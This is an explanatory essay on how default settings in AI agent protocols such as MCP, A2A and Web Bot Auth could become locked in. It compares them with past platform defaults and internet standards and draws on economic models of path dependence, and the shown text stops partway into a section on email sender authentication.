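# Default Settings in AI Agent Infrastructure and the Risk of Long-Term Lock-In

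## What AI agent infrastructure is and where its defaults are set

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as browsing, buying or running software, with limited supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most of what agents do involves somebody else's system, such as a shop's catalogue, a bank's payment page or another company's agent. They reach those systems through shared protocols, which are agreed formats for requests and replies, and each protocol comes with defaults. A default is what happens when nobody makes a choice. For example, defaults determine whether a shop checks who sent an agent, and how long an agent's permission to spend lasts, for everyone who hasn't decided otherwise.

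Many defaults are easy to change later, but others become hard to change as the installed base (the systems already built on a standard) grows. Lock-in occurs when a choice persists because changing it would take too much money or effort, or would need too many parties to move together. Path dependence is the broader pattern in which a later outcome depends on the order of earlier choices as well as on present merits. Agent protocols are young (the most widely used one turned two in November 2026), so much about them is still easy to change, though it is hard to tell which defaults will stay that way.

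### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a parent asks a personal agent to buy school supplies for under $60. In August 2026, Angie Jones, vice-president of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that houses several agent protocols, described how this purchase would work if the existing pieces worked together. They do not yet do so reliably, and no single protocol covers a full purchase across the web. Jones started from a complaint by her friend Debbie O'Brien, who has to step in when her agent restocks groceries or buys supplies for her children, because website operators have spent years blocking bots.

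The agent first needs the shopping list. If the list is in the parent's notes app, the agent can fetch it over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It uses access that the parent granted earlier through OAuth, the web's usual standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another. The agent then needs a shop. The Universal Commerce Protocol, developed by Google and Shopify, lets it find out what a merchant's systems support and read current product information. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have a similar standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. OpenAI built it around purchases in ChatGPT and narrowed it in March 2026 to finding products. Some merchants run their own agents, which the parent's agent can deal with over Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for finding other agents and handing tasks to them.

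Many shops support none of this, so the agent opens the ordinary website and runs into a filter, usually a CAPTCHA, which is a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors. The site's operator can't reliably distinguish a legitimate shopping agent from a bot that scrapes stock or commits fraud. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, led the drafting of Web Bot Auth, an alternative based on authentication, which means checking who or what is making a request. The agent signs its web requests cryptographically, and the merchant checks the signature.

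Authorization means deciding what the requester may do, and it requires more than a signature. The merchant and the payment firm want evidence that the parent approved this shop and this amount, and one group of protocols provides it as a signed record of the parent's limits. The agent then pays with a restricted credential instead of the real card number and returns with a receipt. The payment travels over a payment rail, which is a system that moves money, such as a card network, a bank transfer scheme or a stablecoin ledger. Throughout, the agent uses limited authority that the parent passed to it. Passing on this authority is called delegation, and withdrawing it is called revocation. In Jones's sketch, the parent can revoke it at any time.

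### What counts as infrastructure

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) groups these pieces under the term "agent infrastructure", defined as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents interact with, and affect, their environments. Training a model to follow instructions changes the agent itself, so the paper classes it as a system-level intervention rather than infrastructure. It draws an analogy with road safety, where driver training is system-level and traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras are infrastructure. The two usually complement each other, though a roundabout also slows down untrained drivers.

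Chan and colleagues give agent infrastructure three functions:

- **Attribution** connects actions and properties to particular agents, users or other parties. It includes binding an agent to a legal identity, certifying claims about it, and giving an ID to each agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, history and tools.
- **Interaction** infrastructure shapes how agents deal with others. Examples are separate channels for agent traffic, oversight layers through which a person can step in, communication protocols, and devices that hold agents to their commitments.
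- **Response** means detecting and remedying harmful actions, through incident reports and through rollbacks that undo what an agent did.

In the school-supplies purchase, the Web Bot Auth signature serves attribution, and the Universal Commerce Protocol and A2A serve interaction. Response seems to have little support. Jones's table of the commerce protocols lists five responsibilities, from connecting to a merchant to paying for digital services, but none covers reversing a purchase or reporting a fault. Elsewhere in the piece, she warns that a system that can complete a payment but cannot explain or reverse it is not ready to act for people at scale.

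Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs and communication protocols are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas an oversight layer or a rollback tool helps its owner even if hardly anyone else has one. They offer this as advice on where to focus limited effort, but it also affects how easily infrastructure can be replaced. A company can quickly replace its own oversight layer, but it needs other parties' cooperation to replace a shared identifier.

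Chan and colleagues exclude memory systems from their definition of agent infrastructure because they count them among the parts that let an agent operate at all. But memory is a large part of persistence, the continuation of an agent's memory, operation or identity beyond a single task. An agent that uses what it learned in one shop when dealing with the next affects outsiders much as a protocol does, so the default settings for memory raise the same questions whether or not memory counts as infrastructure.

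### MCP, A2A and OAuth

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, released MCP on 25 November 2024. Until then, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). With MCP, the owner of a tool or data source sets up one server, a program that describes what it offers and answers requests, and any AI application that supports the protocol can use it. The protocol has already changed a good deal. The timeline in Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), *Two Years of MCP Builders*, lists five versions of the specification. The March 2025 version added remote servers and authorization, and the July 2026 version made the protocol "stateless". Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) explains that each request now includes the details needed to process it, so any available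 server can take it.

A2A handles communication between agents. An agent's operator publishes an agent card, a structured description of what the agent can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and hand over tasks without a person arranging it. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and then gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signatures to agent cards so that a reader can verify whose card it is. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes users including Huawei, which made A2A the protocol between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside individual apps.

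OAuth is much older than either and is not specific to AI. A user who wants an agent to read a calendar goes to the calendar service's own login page and approves a stated range of access. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent presents with each request. The agent never learns the password, and the user can revoke the token without changing the password. PostHog's *MCP leaderboard* shows that 83.9% of sign-ins to one software company's MCP server go through OAuth and 16.1% through a personal API key, a secret that the user creates and gives to the agent. The split may differ at other companies, partly because many of this server's visitors are coding agents. Each OAuth token belongs to one service, and Chan and colleagues note that it cannot link an agent's activity across services or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

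The Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, now hosts both MCP and A2A. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded it in December 2025, with MCP as one of its first three projects. A2A joined in August 2026 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). By 22 October 2026, the foundation had 305 members, and its newcomers included the US standards agency NIST and the browser maker Mozilla (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). It hosted ten projects, according to a second announcement that day (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

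The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project controls its own technical direction, according to the project blog of the Model Context Protocol (2025). Within MCP, the lead maintainers have the final say. The project's governance page calls them "Benevolent Dictator for Life", an old open-source joke title. Den Delimarsky became a lead maintainer in April 2026, alongside David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's two creators, and the project also added a core maintainer from Amazon Web Services (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A very small group can therefore change what the specification requires, but it cannot change the software that thousands of companies have already built on it. That existing software is likely to account for most of the difficulty of correcting a bad default.

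### Four places where a default is set

Defaults are most visible in the specification, which lists what every implementation must do and what it may leave out. An optional feature is in effect absent by default, because a developer can ignore it without breaking any rule. For example, the first version of MCP had no authorization, and the maintainers have kept it optional since.

Many developers never read the specification closely. They install a software development kit (SDK) or start from a template, and its programmers' choices carry over into what they build. PostHog, for example, counts which AI models call its server mostly by relying on agents to report their own model, and these reports can be wrong. The exception is Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which by default sends this information in the metadata of its requests. OpenAI has published the command-line version of Codex as open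 source, so a developer who builds on the code may well inherit this behaviour without noticing.

Companies also set defaults in their products. In November 2026, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced that elicitation, which lets an MCP server pause a task to ask the user a question, was generally available in Claude. *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gave two examples. The database host Supabase can ask for confirmation before it creates a paid project or runs a destructive command, and GitHub, which hosts software code, can require the user to type a repository's name before an agent deletes it. Elicitation had by then been in the MCP specification for seventeen months, since June 2025, so a safeguard's presence in a specification is weak evidence that users will encounter it.

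Intermediaries, the firms and systems that filter traffic between an agent and its destination, also set defaults. The CAPTCHA in O'Brien's way is one such default, set to keep out automated visitors unless the operator has arranged otherwise. Neither O'Brien nor the maker of her agent could switch it off. Companies are building similar control points for their own agents. One of the foundation's projects, agentgateway, manages routing and policy at the boundary between agents and the systems they run on.

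A default in one place can override a default in another. If a large traffic filter starts to reject unsigned requests, signing becomes compulsory in practice, even if the specification allows unsigned requests. Similarly, a strict rule in the specification achieves little if the popular SDK skips the check. How hard a default will be to change depends on which of these places sets it in practice. A company can change a product setting in its next update, while a new rule in a specification has to be adopted by everyone who implements it.

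### Three different things called lock-in

In industry announcements, lock-in nearly always means that a customer cannot easily leave a vendor. When the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) launched, Cloudflare's chief technology officer praised open protocols for letting people build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in", and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) promised engineers freedom from "platform lock-in". Open standards under neutral governance are a reasonable remedy for that problem.

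They don't help an industry that cannot leave a standard. An industry can get stuck this way, even if nobody owns the standard, when everyone would gain from a better one but nobody gains from switching alone. Neutral governance may even make this more likely, since companies that would refuse a competitor's private protocol will adopt a shared one, and the installed base grows faster. This problem is easy to confuse with control by an owner. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) describes MCP as a strategic asset because whoever owns the protocol owns the layer that rival agents must use, but Anthropic had given the protocol away almost a year before. If MCP proves hard to replace, it will be because so many systems depend on it.

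Long-term lock-in means that a feature of society persists for centuries or longer, with little chance of reversal. This is a much stronger condition than a standard being hard to replace. An industry could be stuck with a poor protocol for thirty years, at enormous expense, and still not meet it. Showing that a hard-to-replace standard would lead to a lasting social arrangement requires a further argument about what the standard controls, and download counts cannot provide that argument.

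### How far the protocols had spread by late 2026

Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's SDKs in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate use because automated build systems repeatedly fetch the same package. But the Agentic AI Foundation also reported growth in actual calls, with ChatGPT users making 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January.

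Many MCP servers are available, but installs appear to be concentrated in a few. On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex, which publishes *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, listed 78,140 servers and could find install counts for fewer than a third of them. Ten packages accounted for about 65% of the installs it measured. The site is little known and its counts are rough, but if the concentration is even approximately right, the maintainers of a few packages have more influence over the defaults most agents encounter than the maintainers of all the other servers do.

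A2A has over 150 supporting organisations, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built support for it into their cloud services. A list of supporters is weaker evidence of use than a count of calls. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared downloads and programming activity across agent protocols as of 19 November 2026 and found that the heavily announced specifications were often not the widely used ones. Even so, it concluded that tool access and agent communication had largely converged on MCP and A2A.

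That is a change from a year earlier. IETF's *AI Protocols* (2025), an individual's October 2025 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's core standards, described MCP, A2A and Cisco's AGNTCY framework as partly overlapping efforts that might become the foundation for the next wave of internet communication. New protocols kept appearing all the same. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, counted three unrelated protocols abbreviated ACP and quoted an analyst who called the situation a "land grab". Much of the newer activity concerns discovery, which is how agents find services. Branscombe explains that discovery attracts interest because whoever controls it also influences which services agents find easily, or at all.

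| Layer | Approaches in late 2026 | State |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to tools and data | MCP | Largely converged |
| Agent to agent | A2A; Agent Network Protocol | Largely converged on A2A |
| Finding agents and services | Agentic Resource Discovery; AGNTCY; A2A's agent cards | Contested |
| Identifying the agent behind a request | Web Bot Auth; Trusted Agent Protocol; KYA-OS | Contested, with Web Bot Auth ahead on downloads |
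| Proving what the principal approved | Agent Payments Protocol and Verifiable Intent, both for purchases | Contested |
| Connecting to a merchant | Universal Commerce Protocol; Agentic Commerce Protocol | Overlapping |
| Restricted payment credentials | Separate schemes from Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express | No open standard |

Edwards singles out identity and delegation as the least settled layers. He runs two identity companies, which gives him a reason to see an opening there, but Mazin Gilbert, the Agentic AI Foundation's executive director, described much the same gap in October 2026. Gilbert said member organisations were asking how agents authenticate and who is accountable when an agent acts on their behalf. Web Bot Auth, the leading candidate for filling this gap, covers only part of it. Its signature identifies the agent making a request, but not whom the agent is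 acting for or what that person authorised it to do.

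## Which settings people leave unchanged: evidence from platforms

A company can change a setting in its own product with the next update, yet many such settings last for decades. This is partly because users mostly leave settings as they find them, and partly because companies often earn money from a default and have little reason to change it.

### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) identifies ease, endorsement and endowment as the three main reasons people stay with a preset option. Keeping the preset option is easy, while switching takes time and attention, so people often ask only whether the preset is good enough and never compare it with the others. Endorsement means people assume that whoever set the default was recommending it, and the effect weakens when they distrust that party. Endowment comes from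 loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Once people regard the preset option as what they already have, giving it up feels like a loss.

The best-known evidence comes from pensions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a US workplace pension, in April 1998. The company put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they opted out. Employees hired in the year before had to sign up themselves. By mid-1999, 86% of the automatically enrolled group were in the plan, compared with 49% of the earlier group, even though the earlier group had been at the company longer. Around 60% of participants in the newer group had kept both the 3% rate and the preset fund, a combination almost nobody had picked when they had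 to choose for themselves. The default brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but it also seems to have kept some others at a lower rate than they would have chosen.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. Opt-out defaults raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, and by about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. But results varied widely, and chance variation between samples accounted for only about 2% of the spread. Opt-out defaults significantly raised uptake in 46 datasets, made no clear difference in ten and lowered it in two.

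Some of the variation had a pattern. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices, and larger when the design suggested a recommendation or an existing state of affairs. The difficulty of switching made no measurable difference, but the experiments had hardly varied it, so this result doesn't show that burying a setting several menus deep has no effect. Difficulty varies more in real institutions. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

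Researchers also disagree about how far to trust averages of this kind. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes two reanalyses of research on nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented). Both put the average effect close to zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Replication Index objects to treating that average as the main finding, and Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless with or without the correction. The reanalyses don't overturn the findings on defaults, because they also cover other nudges, such as reminders. A check by Jachimowicz and colleagues also suggested that the missing studies had larger effects. Data Colada's objection still applies to the 0.68 figure, which is good evidence that defaults often matter a great deal but doesn't reliably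 predict what any particular default will do.

A default's large initial effect can also fade. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied automatic pension policies at nine firms. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on pensions, reports that they compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the policy change with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income, according to the summary by Laibson and Beshears (2024). People changed jobs, and many withdrew their savings when they did. Some of the plans also raised contributions automatically over time, but only 39% of the employees with that default took the first increase. One year's participation at one employer is therefore a poor guide to the lasting result. Changing phones may well have the opposite effect from changing jobs, since a new phone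 tends to bring back the manufacturer's settings.

### Google's paid place as the default search engine

Google pays browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. It paid them more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The same court ruled in 2024 that Google used exclusive agreements of this kind to maintain an illegal monopoly in search.

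The default is worth so much because most searches go through whichever engine is preset. The payments give phone and browser makers a reason to keep it. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who co-founded a rival search engine after running Google's advertising business, testified that the payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place". Apple's services chief, Eddy Cue, could not disagree that the money had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. The default therefore lasted because of users' inertia and because the phone and browser makers able to change it were earning billions from it.

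The federal government and a group of states asked Judge Amit Mehta to ban Google's payments for default placement. Their economist predicted that a ban could move 31% of searches to competitors, but Mehta found that figure too speculative. He accepted the reasoning behind a ban but refused to impose one, mainly because it could hurt the companies that receive the payments. Those companies would probably keep Google anyway because it was the best engine available, and Google would save tens of billions of dollars. If they switched, a weaker engine would pay them less. Mozilla feared that the loss of revenue could put its Firefox browser out of business. After more than a decade, other companies had come to depend on the payments, which made them harder to end.

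Mehta's six-year remedy bans exclusive contracts, limits default deals to one year at a time and makes Google share some search data with competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that December with the final judgment, also covers generative AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reported that Google must therefore also renegotiate its AI app's default position on phones every year. Eugene Kimmelman has criticised the decision for identifying the payments as the centre of the monopoly and then letting them continue. Yearly contracts give rivals a regular chance to bid, but Google can still outbid them each time, and Mehta acknowledged that continued payments might weaken the other remedies.

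Both sides have appealed. Enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop the payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue in their brief, quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to throw out the whole ruling, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the existing order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching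 With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Do people keep Google because they like it?

Google's defenders say people keep the default because they prefer it. One way to check is a choice screen, which presents several options and makes the user pick one, so nobody ends up with Google through inaction.

Most of the evidence suggests that choice screens take little market share from Google. Android phones in Europe have shown them since 2020, and Mehta's September opinion cites a study that found they reduced Google's market share by between 0.5% and 1.5%. It also cites a model of US desktop search by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in which a choice screen lowers Google's share by 1.3 percentage points. Mehta declined to order choice screens, partly because of this evidence and partly because courts avoid redesigning products. The European design also had faults. Until 2021, for instance,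 Google made rival search engines bid for places on the screen.

However, when the same model simulated making Microsoft's Bing the default on desktop browsers, Google's share fell significantly because many people who preferred Google never got round to switching back. If many users would stay with whichever engine was the default, their staying with Google is weak evidence of what they want. Search data from Microsoft's Edge browser also suggests that many people keep the default. The 2024 ruling recorded that Bing, the default on Edge, handled about 80% of searches there, although people who like Microsoft's products are presumably more likely to use Edge.

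A choice screen also measures preferences shaped by years of using the old default, since few users have tried anything else. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, about a third of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. A choice screen had a much larger effect where users already knew a strong competitor. After Russia's competition authority obtained one for Android phones in 2017, the local search engine Yandex's share of searches on those phones rose from a little over a third to about half within roughly two years.

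The objection is partly right. Most people probably do prefer Google to the alternatives they know, and forcing a worse default on them would hurt them. But the fact that people keep a default doesn't show that it is harmless. Someone who wants to know whether users like a setting should make some of them choose, ideally after they have tried the alternative.

### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website asks the browser to store and send back on later visits. Lou Montulli, an engineer at Netscape, invented cookies in 1994 so that online shops could keep track of what was in a customer's basket. Web pages often load images and advertisements from other companies' servers, and Netscape's browser let those servers set cookies too, which are called third-party cookies. An advertising company that served content to thousands of sites could use them to recognise the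 same browser on each one and record what its user read and bought.

In RFC 2109, a 1997 cookie standard that Montulli co-wrote, the Internet Engineering Task Force told browser makers to block most third-party cookies unless the user chose to allow them. Netscape and Microsoft left them on by default. Advertising companies were already building businesses on these cookies, and few users knew that the setting existed, so the browser's default determined what happened for almost everyone. When the task force revised the standard in 2011, it left the decision to browser makers.

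Browser makers with less to lose than Google changed the default for third-party cookies. Apple's Safari had restricted these cookies since 2003 and blocked them completely in March 2020. Firefox began blocking third-party cookies from known trackers by default in 2019. Google's main business is advertising, and its Chrome browser is the most widely used. In January 2020 it announced that it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years, then postponed the date several times. In July 2024 it decided to ask users to choose instead, and in April 2025 it dropped that planned prompt as well.

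Google's advertising income only partly explains the retreat. Other advertising companies and publishers objected that without third-party cookies they would depend on Google, which had plenty of data from its own services. Britain's competition regulator took up the complaint and in 2022 obtained legally binding commitments from Google about how it would remove the cookies. Google was technically able to switch them off in a single Chrome release, but by then so much of the advertising market relied on them that doing so raised a competition problem.

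### Apple's tracking prompt

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that identifies the same phone across different companies' apps. Before 2021, apps could read it by default. Users could turn this off in the phone's settings, and industry estimates suggest that between a fifth and a third did. The default benefited advertisers and the app makers that earned money from targeted advertisements.

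In April 2021 Apple released iOS 14.5, which required every app to ask before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. The analytics firm Flurry found that only about 4% of US users and 12% of users worldwide allowed it in the first weeks, though the worldwide figure rose to around a quarter within a year. Estimates depend on which apps and users are counted. AppsFlyer, another measurement company, put the rate close to half among people who saw the prompt. Even on that estimate, far fewer people shared their advertising identifier than before. Meta's finance chief told investors in February 2022 that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year.

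Apple replaced a setting that few people had seen with a question that they had to answer, so the drop reflects both the new starting point and the fact that users finally noticed. Apple's motives are open to question, since it sells advertising itself. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the way it had introduced the prompt. Still, a default that had supported a large part of mobile advertising for years disappeared quickly as people installed a routine update, and neither advertisers nor app makers could prevent it.

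### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was an attempt to give users the same kind of control on the web. When the option was on, the browser added a signal to each request indicating that the user did not want to be tracked. Privacy researchers proposed it in 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission backed it in 2010, and the main browsers soon supported it. It was off by default, which suited the advertising industry.

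In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal, which asks websites not to track the user, unless users turned it off. Advertisers replied that a signal sent by default didn't express anybody's choice, and the draft standard also required a deliberate decision by the user. Roy Fielding, one of the draft's editors, changed the widely used Apache web server to ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Yahoo refused to honour it from that browser, and in 2014 stopped honouring it from all browsers. Microsoft gave up the default in 2015. The standard's working group closed in 2019 without completing it. Apple removed the option from Safari that year, and Firefox removed it in 2025.

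Microsoft controlled whether its browser sent the signal, but not what websites did with it. Apple's prompt worked because iOS withholds the identifier from an app that lacks permission. A law can require websites to honour a signal that the browser maker cannot enforce. Global Privacy Control, a later browser signal that works in much the same way, has legal force in California, where the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle a case that partly concerned its failure to honour such signals.

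### A test for platform defaults

These histories suggest asking who sees a default setting, who profits from it, and whether one firm can change the outcome by itself.

| Default | Who saw the setting | Who profited | Could one firm change the outcome? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google as search engine | Users could see it, though few changed it | Google and the companies it paid | Yes, each phone or browser maker on its own products | Payments continue, in one-year contracts |
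| Third-party cookies allowed | Few users | Advertisers, publishers and Google | Yes, each browser maker in its own browser | Blocked in Safari, kept in Chrome |
| Apps can read the iPhone identifier | Few users before 2021 | App makers and advertisers | Yes, Apple | Reversed in one update |
| Do Not Track switched off | Few users | Advertisers and websites | No, since websites could ignore the signal | Abandoned |

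If few people see a setting, user pressure is unlikely to change it, and users' keeping it is almost no evidence that they approve. Whether the controlling firm profits from a setting helps predict what the firm will do. Apple and Google each controlled a default that advertisers relied on, but Google had far more advertising revenue at stake. Payments from other firms also matter, since Apple's interest in keeping Google Search came entirely from a contract.

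The question about control needs the most care, because someone who can change a setting may not be able to change the outcome. Where one firm does control the outcome, a default can last for many years and still end suddenly if the firm's interests change or a regulator steps in. A default's age is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to reverse. The firm can remove a safe default as easily as it can correct a bad one, so a buyer who relies on a safe default should get it written into the contract.

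Suppose a shopping agent buys from a particular retailer unless the user names another. Few users would notice, and the agent's maker might earn a commission and could change the retailer at any time. This default would probably last as long as the commission did, and a regulator that wanted to end it would have to deal with only one company. Much the same is true of many memory settings in agent products. The format in which agents sign their requests is harder to change, because its value depends on how many other companies accept it, and no single firm can make them all switch.

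## Which standards are costly to replace: evidence from internet protocols

Engineers have tried to replace or repair several of the internet's basic protocols, which no single firm controls. One effort is about half finished after more than thirty years, while another doubled its protocol's share of use in just over four years. Comparing these efforts helps show which agent defaults would be hard to undo.

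### Network effects and switching costs

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect, since each new subscriber is one more person to call. An indirect effect works through a related market, as when a computer's popularity leads developers to write more software for it. Agent protocols probably have both. Each new company that runs an A2A agent gives the others one more company to deal with through A2A. Each new application that supports MCP gives toolmakers another reason to set up an MCP server, and every other application that supports MCP can use that server too.

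A switching cost is an investment, such as staff training or custom code, that a buyer would have to repeat with a new supplier. A company that faces only a switching cost can decide by itself whether to switch. A network effect can keep the same company from switching even if switching is free, because the new product is of little use until others move too. According to *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), both can tie a whole market to early choices when products are incompatible.

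Early adopters have more influence than later ones, which Klemperer calls "excess early power". For agent protocols, the early adopters are mostly developers who want something that works this month, and the people who will depend on the same protocols in ten years have little influence.

### Arthur's adoption model

The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of how chance events can settle a contest between two technologies. He set it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in a journal in 1989.

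In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, to replace worn-out equipment. Each picks technology A or B and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also benefits from each person who has already adopted the technology they choose. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

Suppose that people who prefer B value its features 10 units more than A's, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.5 units. They will choose A anyway if

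0.5 × (adopters of A) > 10 + 0.5 × (adopters of B),

which is the same as A leading by more than 10 / 0.5 = 20 adopters. Until then each person follows their own taste, and A's lead goes up or down by one as if on the toss of a coin. Once the lead reaches 21, the next person who prefers B chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards. If the people who prefer A have the mirror-image preference, B wins for good when it leads by 21. On average one side wins after 21 × 21 = 441 adopters, though individual runs vary widely. Someone who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

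Merit still affects which standard is likely to win. If the people who prefer A preferred it by 20 units instead of 10, B would need a lead of more than 40 to win them over, and A would win about two-thirds of the time.

In the model, delay also makes it more expensive to win adopters for B. When A leads by 100, its larger following is worth 50 units to a newcomer who prefers B, so B's supporters would have to pay that person more than 40 units to choose B. At a lead of 1,000, they would have to pay more than 490 units for one new adopter. Arthur concluded that small taxes or subsidies lose their effect once a technology has locked in.

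Arthur's model makes lock-in more likely than it is in practice because it assumes that nobody waits or switches from one technology to the other. He also found that both technologies can survive if the benefit of extra adopters levels off. A good translator between two protocols would have a similar effect, because people using the less popular one could still reach everyone else.

### The dispute over QWERTY

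In 1985, the economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. He argued that typists learned QWERTY because most machines had it, and that manufacturers built QWERTY machines because typists knew it, even though August Dvorak had designed a much better layout in the 1930s. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that Dvorak's layout was better.

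Historians have since cast doubt on whether QWERTY was an accident. Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, swung up one after the other. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) describes a count of how often this would have happened in typing the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. QWERTY put consecutive letters on adjacent typebars only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times for Dvorak's layout. QWERTY therefore suited the machine it was designed for, but it has also outlasted that machine by more than a century. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) took similar evidence as strong support for the view that history shaped the keyboard. QWERTY is still a reasonable example of a standard persisting, though a poor example of a market choosing an inferior standard by chance.

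In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general objection. They divided path dependence into three degrees:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, because the alternatives were no better.
- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- **Third-degree:** people knew enough to choose better, and a workable arrangement would have left them better off, but they failed to make it.

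Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but think the third is rare because it leaves profits unclaimed. In Arthur's example, the first adopter gets 10 units from technology A and only 4 from B, although B's payoff grows faster and would be better for everyone if enough people chose it. Each newcomer chooses A, so nobody adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could subsidise the first adopters and recover the money later. They imagine landowners in two towns competing for firms that benefit from being near each other. With 100 firms expected, the owner in the better town could profitably spend up to 2,090 units on attracting them, and the other owner only 1,450. They also cite video recorders. Sony's Betamax had a two-year start in the United States but lost within months to VHS, which could record for longer.

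David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, answers that path dependence describes how a process unfolds and doesn't imply that the result is inefficient. He also objects to the third-degree test, which counts a situation as a serious failure only if people would gain from leaving it after all switching costs. Rational people would already have left. The switching costs may themselves be the damage, since a different early choice could have avoided them. People often patch a bad system instead of replacing it, so part of the harm is years of repair work. Klemperer adds that nothing could have persuaded early typists to wait for a better keyboard, so the market was never a proper test of whether waiting was worthwhile.

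Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a standard's survival doesn't show that it is bad. However, their remedy requires an owner who can pay others to adopt a better version and keep the gains, and nobody owns an open protocol such as MCP in that sense. The distinction between foreseeable and unforeseeable mistakes also doesn't help much in estimating the cost of replacing a standard, since both cost the same to undo. Internet protocols are better evidence than keyboards because engineers broadly agreed on what was wrong with the protocols and recorded their attempts to fix it.

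### Email without sender authentication

SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, dates from 1982. It lets the sending server put any address in the "from" line and gives the receiving server no way to check it. This was tolerable when the network connected a few hundred computers at universities, companies and government sites. Once the public was online, anyone could send email that appeared to come from a bank.

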